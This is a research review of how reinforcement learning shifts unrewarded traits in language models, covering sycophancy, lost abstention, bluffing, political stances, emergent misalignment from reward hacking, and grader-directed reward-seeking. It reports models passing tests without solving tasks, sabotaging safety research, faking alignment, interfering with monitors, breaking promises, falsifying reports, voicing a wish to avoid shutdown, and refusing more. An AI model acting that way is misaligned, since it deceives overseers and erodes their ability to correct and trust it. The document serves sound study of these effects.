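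Hamidieh and colleagues start from several models already trained on other rewards, and don't assume that training reaches the ideal. They measure how training changed each model's probabilities for sample answers, then use regression to find the mixture of those changes that best matches the new reward. Combining the models' token probabilities in the same proportions predicts the new policy without training it. How well the mixture matches the reward on held-out answers indicates whether to trust the prediction.

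In maths tests, the previews came close to the trained models in accuracy and answer length. The rewards covered both of these, so the tests don't show that a preview would predict a change in a trait that wasn't rewarded. Trying this would be easy, since researchers could sample from the preview and score any trait they chose.

### Correlations that change during training

Shapira and colleagues prove that, as 1/β increases, the trait level changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward under the policy at that value of 1/β. The starting model's covariance therefore gives only the initial rate. In the feature experiment of Soubki and colleagues, the features' correlations with reward before training matched the direction of most changes but not their size.

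Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, provide a case where a trait changed direction. They rewarded models for confidence in their own answers, so correctness was the unrewarded trait. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500:

| Training step | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
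| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

(The paper prints 235 as the number correct in any format at step 40, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers seem to have changed places.)

For the first 20 steps, confidence was correlated with finishing the answer in the required format, so the usual accuracy score rose. Once the format errors were gone, fixing them could no longer raise the score, and the model began to settle on wrong answers too quickly. The team did not measure this correlation at each step. Confidence also depends on the policy, so the reward changed during training, whereas the formula assumes a fixed reward. Either way, an extrapolation from the first 20 steps would have been wrong by step 40.

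### Prompts that earn no reward

Changes are hardest to forecast on prompts outside the training set. In the hint experiment of Soubki and colleagues, every evaluation prompt had a wrong hint, and models trained on mostly correct hints ended up following almost all of the wrong ones. Applied to the evaluation prompts, the formula wrongly predicts that hint-following will fall. If the starting model guesses among four options, copying the wrong hint would earn 0, while any other answer would earn 1/3 on average.

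The rewards on the training prompts predict the change better, since the models became deferential in exactly the conditions where copying the hint earned more than guessing. But even this forecast differs from the theory, because the real model learned one habit for all prompts, while the ideal policy would treat each prompt separately, copying the right hints and rejecting the wrong ones.

Reflection ran into the same problem with a much larger model. Some of its training tasks involved simulated users who held back information, so the model had to ask for it. The trained model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Scoring the starting model's answers to those conversations would not have revealed the problem, because the model was rewarded for asking questions on other prompts. A short pilot run, with the trait measured on ordinary conversations after a few updates,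 would have been more likely to reveal it.

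## Trait changes under rewards that worked as intended

A reward can have side effects even when it works as intended. In the studies below, models earned reward by doing the intended task, such as solving a maths problem or writing the answer people prefer, and researchers measured what else had changed.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., December 2022) compared models after different amounts of preference training, including none. The reward came from a learned model of human preferences. In each sycophancy prompt, a user gave a short biography and a view on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked the model to choose between two positions. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the user's position over 90% of the time on philosophy and language research. It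 already agreed with users before preference training, and more training made little difference. With more preference training, however, models expressed stronger political opinions and a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

The shutdown result relies on models' self-reports, and the sycophancy result was hard to reproduce on other models. When the blogger nostalgebraist asked OpenAI's base models the language-research questions in 2023, the models showed little or no sycophancy.

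Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the later disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. Even the base models moved towards an answer suggested before the question, and they moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every later checkpoint did so more often than its base model. Perez's team had measured the first behaviour, while several later studies measured the second.

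Yao and colleagues also found that post-training makes models much firmer in their answers, which can make a count of changed answers misleading. Suppose a suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 at both checkpoints, and the model's original answer leads by 1 at the earlier checkpoint and by 5 at the later one. The suggestion would change only the earlier model's answer, so the later model would look less sycophantic even though its log-odds shifted just as much.

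### What the reward stage added

To find out what rewards contribute, we need to compare models just before and just after the reward stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. Both went through supervised training, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then training with verifiable rewards. One test used the opinion prompts from 2022. Another challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions, and a third looked for flattery and evasion in personal advice. These are the percentages of sycophantic answers after each stage:

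| Model and test | Supervised | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, opinions | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, challenged facts | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, personal advice | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, opinions | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3, challenged facts | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, personal advice | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The reward stage hardly changed Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, it raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points, more than either earlier stage of post-training, and roughly tripled the odds of agreeing. The cause is unknown. The team traced sycophancy in the supervised and preference data by scoring the answers, but the released data for the reward stage contain only prompts and rewards. The test also excluded answers with no clear stance. If the reward stage made OLMo 3 take a clear stance more often, the scores before and after it would cover somewhat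 different sets of prompts.

Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly present by the end of supervised training, partly because the score at that point is always at least 85% of the final score. On the opinion test, this ratio overstates how much sycophancy is present by then, because a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time. OLMo 3's agreement was 29.6 points above 50% after supervised training and 43.5 points above it at the end, so only 68% of the final excess was already present.

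One kind of sycophancy rose during the reward stage of this same OLMo 3 model, but another kind, measured with a different test, stayed about level. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 general-knowledge questions in 11 ways. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised training and 32% after DPO, with little change through the reward stage.

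Blank and colleagues also have good evidence about the cause of the rise under DPO. In much of the preference data, a large model wrote the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected answers. The labels were mostly right about quality, but the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. The answers themselves looked neutral, and only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact. Training on this part of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the team swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

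An average can also stay level while the model starts yielding on different questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories by writing a moral verdict into the conversation as the model's own and then having the user disagree. Between the base and released models, the extra share of verdicts that models abandoned under disagreement typically rose or fell by 11 points.

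They also tested whether an earlier checkpoint could predict on which questions the final model would yield to pressure, after accounting for its answers without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, the checkpoint before the reward stage removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a different model trained from the same base. The reward stage therefore left mostly intact the pattern of which questions the model yielded on. For five OLMo 3 models trained with rewards directly from the base, the base removed 33% to 94% of the error, so reward training alone can preserve the pattern or change much of it.

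### Fewer refusals after training on solvable problems

The clearest side effect of a correct-answer reward is on the willingness to say "I don't know". Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used PPO for 200 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The evaluation had three sets of unanswerable questions:

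- 600 maths problems from UMWP, a collection labelled by people
- 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens live
- 246 competition problems that the team had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition

The prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

Refusal fell in all four models. The paper reports falls of more than 80%, but these are relative to low starting rates, which averaged 0–20% across the three sets. In the one case with exact figures for both checkpoints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 30% of the UMWP problems to 8%, a fall of 22 percentage points, or 73% in relative terms.

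Training in effect penalised refusals, although their reward was never negative. Every problem in the ordinary training set had an answer, so a refusal always earned 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earned 0.1 on average. PPO compares each reward with an estimate of what the model usually earns on that prompt. If the estimate is 0.4, a refusal has an advantage of about −0.4, the same as a wrong answer. Training therefore selected directly against refusing solvable problems, and the tendency not to refuse carried over to problems with no solution.

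The remedy was to replace some training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned 1. With 10% of the problems replaced, three of the four models refused far more often:

| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
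| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct well above its original 30% on UMWP. The smallest model hardly changed on maths until 30% of the problems were unanswerable. It may have refused too rarely at first for the reward to reinforce refusals much.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the proportion matters. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart and answers solvable ones correctly with probability q. If a share u of the problems is unanswerable, always refusing earns u and always answering earns (1 − u)q. Refusing pays better if q is below u/(1 − u):

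| Unanswerable problems | Always refusing pays better if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

At 50%, such a model does best by refusing everything. The trained models refused more selectively, but average accuracy on solvable problems still fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. At 10%, most losses on individual tests were 5 points or less, and the largest was 10.

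The weakest part of the study is its definition of refusal, which counts an answer only if the final box contains the exact words "I don't know". A model that explained what was missing but then boxed a guess or a different phrase would count as not refusing, so some of the measured fall in refusals could come from a change in format. A manual check also found that about 13% of the training problems modified to be unanswerable were not valid unanswerable problems.

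Other work supports the main result. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models with reasoning training abstained less than the instruction-tuned models they started from, even in maths and science. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, and made its abstention worse on UMWP. However, s1.1 learned from worked examples without any reward, so not all of the decline in abstention comes from reward training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a training set with about 60% unanswerable problems and a reward for correct abstention. The reward also encouraged models to stop reasoning once they noticed information was missing, which cut their average reasoning on such problems from 1,261 tokens to 591.

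### When honesty has to compete with bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that pays for some claims without checking them. The model examines a program written in Datalog, a logic language. It earns b for declaring the program correct, which the checker can't verify, or r for giving an input that exposes a bug, which it can. To a first approximation, a GRPO update makes the model more honest when

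p × r/b > 1 + κ

Here p is the chance of finding valid evidence of a bug, and κ is a correction term. Suppose b is 0.5, r is 1 and κ is negligible. If the model finds a bug 40% of the time, the left side is 0.8 and bluffing earns more reward. If practice raises the success rate to 70%, the left side becomes 1.4 and honesty earns more. The outcome depends on whether the model gets good at finding bugs before it stops looking for them.

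The order of training matters. In one set of programs, the researchers first gave a large reward for verified bugs and then reduced it. The model remained at least 67% honest in all three seeds. When they used the smaller reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 steps it was still no higher than 47%. A control that gave rewards at random, with the same average reward, did not keep honesty high near the threshold, because random rewards don't teach the model to find bugs.

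After honesty collapsed, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still identify the truth on a second set of programs, so bluffing was not evidence of ignorance. The main limitation is that the researchers chose a task in which the reward for bluffing is known, which is not the case in most training runs.

### Opinions set by supervised training

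Bhatia and colleagues asked when models acquire their stances on contested topics. They trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, and tested them on 50 questions for each of 11 topics. Supervised training changed stances quickly, in directions that depended on the data. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of its answers by 0.38, and that share nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These changes matched the data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

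The team then trained the models on human or AI preferences, using PPO with a separate reward model, DPO, or SimPO, a simplified variant of DPO. On UltraFeedback, a popular preference data set, the supportive share changed as follows:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

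Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference training as minimal, which understates the results on climate change. PPO and SimPO moved the supportive share on that topic by more than 0.15, the size of the shift that counted as a clear effect of Alpaca on immigration. With 50 questions per topic, the estimates are imprecise, but sampling error probably doesn't explain changes this large. If the change on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% margin of error would be ±0.11.

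Almost all of the increase came from neutral answers becoming supportive. The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets differ mainly in style and very little in stance. One possible explanation, which the team did not test, is trait hitchhiking. If raters prefer direct, detailed answers, and such answers take sides more often, neutrality will decline even if no rater cares about the stance.

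The team also tested preferences that were explicitly about stance. Another model wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and the team ran the training twice, swapping the labels the second time. When supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, and lowered it by only 0.02 with the opposite labels. The KL penalty probably limited PPO's changes, since a smaller β allowed larger ones. But it is then unclear why PPO moved the same stance by 0.11 on ordinary preference data, which contained much less information about stance.

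In 2026, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for commercial models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised training, then compared them with the production models, which had also undergone reinforcement learning. The supervised-only and production versions scored similarly on moral dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and a set of 50,000 user prompts. This is close to a null result for the later training stages, but the study compared only end points. The team also warns against assuming that other model families behave the same way.

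### From a narrow task to broader conduct

Some rewards teach a behaviour that then appears in quite different situations. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to defect. After training, it was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before in other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money, and a questionnaire on narcissism.

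The model had done exactly what it was rewarded for. With typical payoffs, defecting against someone who always cooperates earns 5 points per round and cooperating earns 3. The before-and-after comparison is the weakest point because it doesn't show whether learning the selfish strategy or the training itself changed the later answers. A good control would keep the game and the reward but use an opponent that copies the model's previous move. Over ten rounds, constant cooperation would earn 30 points and constant defection only 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others). If selfishness rose after that training too, learning to defect could not be the explanation.

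*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares reasoning models trained with a grader that rewarded accurate answers to models trained with one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Models trained to give wrong answers in a narrow field became increasingly misaligned beyond that field as training went on. The effect was stronger in models without safety training. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, because the model learns from its own answers.

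### Comparing the studies

| Study | Trait change | Evaluation prompts | Checkpoints during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Sycophancy level, political views stronger | Multiple-choice opinion questions | Several amounts of training |
| Yang and colleagues | Agreement with opinions up 11.7 points in OLMo 3 and 1.5 in Tülu 3 during the reward stage | Opinions, far from checkable tasks | Ends of stages |
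| Blank and colleagues | Giving in to challenges up 20 points under DPO, then level | Challenges almost absent from the preference data | Ends of stages |
| Shi and colleagues | Refusal down 22 points in one model | Similar maths without a solution, and factual questions | Yes |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Honesty held or collapsed | Datalog programs, as in training | Yes |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Supportive stance up by as much as 0.20 under PPO | Contested topics, after general preference training | Yes |
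| Google DeepMind | Little difference | Safety tests and user prompts | End points only |
| Jiao and colleagues | More selfish | Other games and a questionnaire | Before and after |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | More misaligned when wrong answers earned reward | Broad conduct, after narrow training | Yes |

The effects are easiest to explain where the trait itself made reward more or less likely in training. Bluffing, defecting and, in the arithmetic experiment, copying hints made it more likely, and refusing made it less likely. Results for sycophancy and political stances, which were less directly linked to reward, varied with the model and the test.

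A behaviour's distance from the training prompts is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether it will change. Shi and colleagues saw refusal fall on factual questions as well as maths, and selfishness spread from one game to a questionnaire. But Cho and colleagues found no average increase in harmful answers after training on verifiable rewards. None of these studies tracked risk-taking, so there is no comparable evidence on whether ordinary rewards make models more reckless.

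Measuring intermediate checkpoints changed some conclusions. When the training data included unanswerable problems, Shi and colleagues' two instruction-tuned models often reached a high refusal rate within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150, a difference not visible in the final scores. Similar measurements in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment could show whether selfishness in other tasks appeared as soon as the model learned to defect, or only after much more training on a strategy it had already mastered.

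## Reward hacking, attention to the grader, and rewards for good conduct

Some rewards have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task. In coding, reward hacking usually means making the tests pass without solving the problem. Several teams have studied whether a model that learns to do this also starts to misbehave in other ways.

### Misalignment that rose with reward hacking

The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025). The researchers gave a Claude model information about how to exploit coding tests, then trained it on exploitable tasks from Anthropic's training runs. As the model learned to use the exploits, it also did worse on evaluations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers'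 aims. Researchers call this spread from one kind of misconduct to others emergent misalignment.

In some runs, hints in the prompt described the exploits. In others, the model first trained on synthetic documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) notes that the documents alone did not raise the Claude model's misalignment score, so the rise must have come later. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the documents did not raise the score only when 99% of the training mixture was ordinary text.

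Misalignment did not spread when Anthropic's researchers prevented reward hacking, or when they used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes exploiting the tests as acceptable. Inoculation prompting is the more informative control because the model still exploits the tests and earns reward for it. The exploits alone can't explain the wider misconduct, so it must also depend on how the prompt presents them.

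Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would normally fail, and described the exploits in the prompt. They ran each condition five times, with 24 GRPO updates per run. Their misalignment score, an average of ten measures, rose as reward hacking appeared. It was lower in runs that never learned to hack and in runs on a repaired version of the tasks. The repaired version is the better control because the researchers chose which runs would use it, while which of the other runs learned to hack was left to chance. Inoculation prompting kept the score about as low as in models that never hacked.

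Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results in March 2026 with two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. Their control was the same training with the exploits disabled. Most of the increase in misalignment came from two tests, which gave the model a chance to interfere with a monitoring system or to make a false accusation against a colleague. These are the percentages of misaligned answers in four of the most misaligned runs:

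| Run | General questions | Questions about alignment | Monitoring | False accusation | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, hints | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Olmo 32B, hints | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20b, hints | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |

In every run, one test contributes more than 70% of the total. Each overall score is the sum of the four test results divided by six, so two evaluations that the team dropped seem to count as zeros. Averaging only the four tests would give the last run about 19%. For that model, the control without exploits also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so part of the change may have come from the training itself.

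The choice of judge also affected the results, because the original judges sometimes labelled gibberish, confusion or evasion as misaligned. The team replaced them with a stricter judge.

### Reward hacking without broad misalignment

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks without hints or synthetic documents. The models had to discover exploits by trial and error, and different tasks required different exploits.

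Both models learned to hack reliably, and the behavior partly carried over to new settings. In held-out coding tests and a chess environment, they attempted exploits more often than the untrained models and succeeded more often. But they missed opportunities that the researchers considered obvious. In a maze task, for example, a model could find the scoring program by looking through the files. The trained models exploited it the few times they found it, but more often they tried their first idea and stopped.

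There was almost no sign of broader misalignment. On the six evaluations from the Anthropic study, scores were near zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test both before and after. On standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment, the rate of misaligned answers was around 1%. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant change.

The researchers then tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that strongly condemned reward hacking. Reward fell briefly, then recovered as the model went back to hacking, and the misalignment scores barely changed. This is a weak test of whether disobedience spreads to other behavior, because the model had already learned to hack before the prompt was added and never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning.

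The four studies differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Information about exploits | Training tasks | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Hints or documents | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with or without documents | 103 problems with wrong tests | Rose with hacking |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Competition programming, three exploits | Inconsistent |
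| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | None | Varied coding tasks, many exploits | Near zero |

Advance information about the exploits could explain the difference. It might lead a model to treat them all as "reward hacking", a category it already associates with bad behaviour. Synthetic documents aren't necessary, because hints alone produced misalignment in the Anthropic study and in Llama. But all three studies that found misalignment used synthetic documents, hints, or both.

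The choice of model may matter just as much. GPT-OSS 120b showed little emergent misalignment in two of the studies. Golechha and colleagues found a minimal increase with hints. When they combined hints with documents, the model learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell. The model can still develop emergent misalignment, since Yudelson and Ivanov produced emergent misalignment in both of their models with supervised fine-tuning.

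The two teams also made opposite suggestions about how the variety of exploits affects misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected greater variety to teach a general tendency to seek reward, which would cause more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov used greater variety and found less misalignment, so they suggest their models might have learned a collection of separate tricks instead. The models, tasks and advance information also differed between the studies, so this result doesn't show which suggestion is right.

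Their training may also have been too weak. They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and they discarded the end of the GPT-OSS run after the model began producing random tokens. A better comparison would be to train the same model on the same tasks with and without hints, using several seeds.

A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post replied that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

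### Measuring attention to the grader

A model can become more focused on its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, without misbehaving on general tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

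If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader gives the same answers as one that follows the developer. We can't tell the two apart using ordinary prompts, however many answers we sample. Describing a conflict between the grader and the developer in the prompt is also unreliable, because the model may disbelieve the description or recognise a test. In one example, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

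Counting how often a model mentions graders in its reasoning can also mislead, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, but the grader affected one checkpoint's behaviour much more than the other's.

The team therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. If the model then writes more of them, it might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like them. The solution is to train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs:

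- In copy A, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
- In copy B, the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in copy A minus the rate in copy B. Three simple kinds of model would give these results:

| Model | Copy A writes comprehensions | Copy B writes comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
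| Always follows users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Ignores both and uses comprehensions 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model can't learn the behaviour by imitation. To compare results across tasks, the team used differences in log-odds, which they kept finite by adding one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each sample.

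To check the method, researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. It also did so on the other three evaluations, except for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version's training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

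### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run without safety training. They tested three neutral choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoint in all three comparisons.

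The pairings without the grader served as controls. The gaps between users and leadership, users and EU law, and leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

These controls can't rule out every alternative explanation. If the late checkpoint learned twice as much from the documents, a grader gap of 0.5 in log-odds might grow to 1, while a gap of zero between users and leadership would stay at zero. The researchers considered this and other explanations, including that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recall the documents, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

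They also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but can't finish the work without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed the two. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
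|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

With about 300 answers per condition, the 95% margin on the early gap is roughly ±7 points, so even the early checkpoint was probably somewhat sensitive to the grader. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint's rate stayed near its original level when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. A second test, in which the model chose whether to falsify reports, also showed a small early gap and a large late one.

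For coding style, the grader gap rose clearly on short Python tasks and on the promise task, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The error bars do not include variation between fine-tuning runs.

All these checkpoints came from one training run, and the released o3 also had safety training. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could mean either that the model ignores the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

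Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, based on GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. In short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points in the GPT-OSS reward hacker, compared with 33 in the original model. For Kimi, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning to exploit tests seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. An evaluation that tests only for broad misconduct could miss this change.

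### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behaviour has beneficial side effects. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to reward 15 traits. They also trained a baseline model with the same amount of computation but only the usual data.

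The traits included truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown. Others were more practical, such as giving useful help in a short answer. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one, a user couldn't find a medical study that the model had apparently cited earlier, and asked about it. A good answer had to withdraw the claim without inventing another source.

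On held-out conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

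Another run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward improved results on seven. This is good evidence that the original reward, rather than exposure to the conversations, caused the gains.

The team also trained a model with beneficial-trait conversations about health only, then tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by an average of 11.3 points across all 19. These are four of the results, with higher scores meaning better behaviour:

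| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The improvement in general misalignment was not statistically significant, but the other three improvements were. The reward never covered coding, so the effect carried over from one subject to another.

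It is less clear that the effect carried over from one trait to another, because some of the 15 traits overlap with the behaviours tested. One trait was pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules that make a task legitimate. This nearly describes not reward hacking, even if the training conversation is about medicine. Truthfulness likewise overlaps with tests of deception. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and see it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies affect many kinds of behaviour.

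The evidence for tendencies shared across alignment evaluations is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on different evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. The strongest shared pattern explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15–21% in shuffled data. To separate spillover from overlap, researchers could, for example, reward only fairness and then measure deception.

Refusals explain some of the gains. The trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110.

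However, seven of those 20 evaluations measured traits that the training had rewarded. These seven improved by an average of 0.199, compared with only 0.061 for the other 13. With refusals excluded, the score for avoiding deception in reasoning fell by only 0.003, and the score on a test of scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals) improved by only 0.002. Refusing can be the right answer to a harmful request, so excluding refusals may also remove some real improvements.

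The trained model was harder to push into bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to give poor medical advice, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The trained model also deteriorated less after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but it was compared there with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reward training might have had the same effect.

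On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, the trained model scored 30.5% and the baseline 23.4%, but this gain is hard to attribute to better conduct. Good habits such as careful planning could have helped, but chance differences between the two training runs could also explain this gain and some of the others.

### What determines the direction

Reinforcement learning worsened conduct in some of these experiments and improved it in others. The side effects of rewarding a behaviour seem to depend partly on what the model already associates with that behaviour.

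Jose and Stastny tested this by creating a new association. They trained Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the outcomes of an action determine whether it is right. Neither the documents alone nor reward hacking alone had much effect on the model's answers to ethical questions. After both, the model gave consequentialist reasons much more often. The reward could not have favoured those answers directly, because all the training problems were about code.

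Undoing an existing association was harder. The researchers trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs with hints alone.

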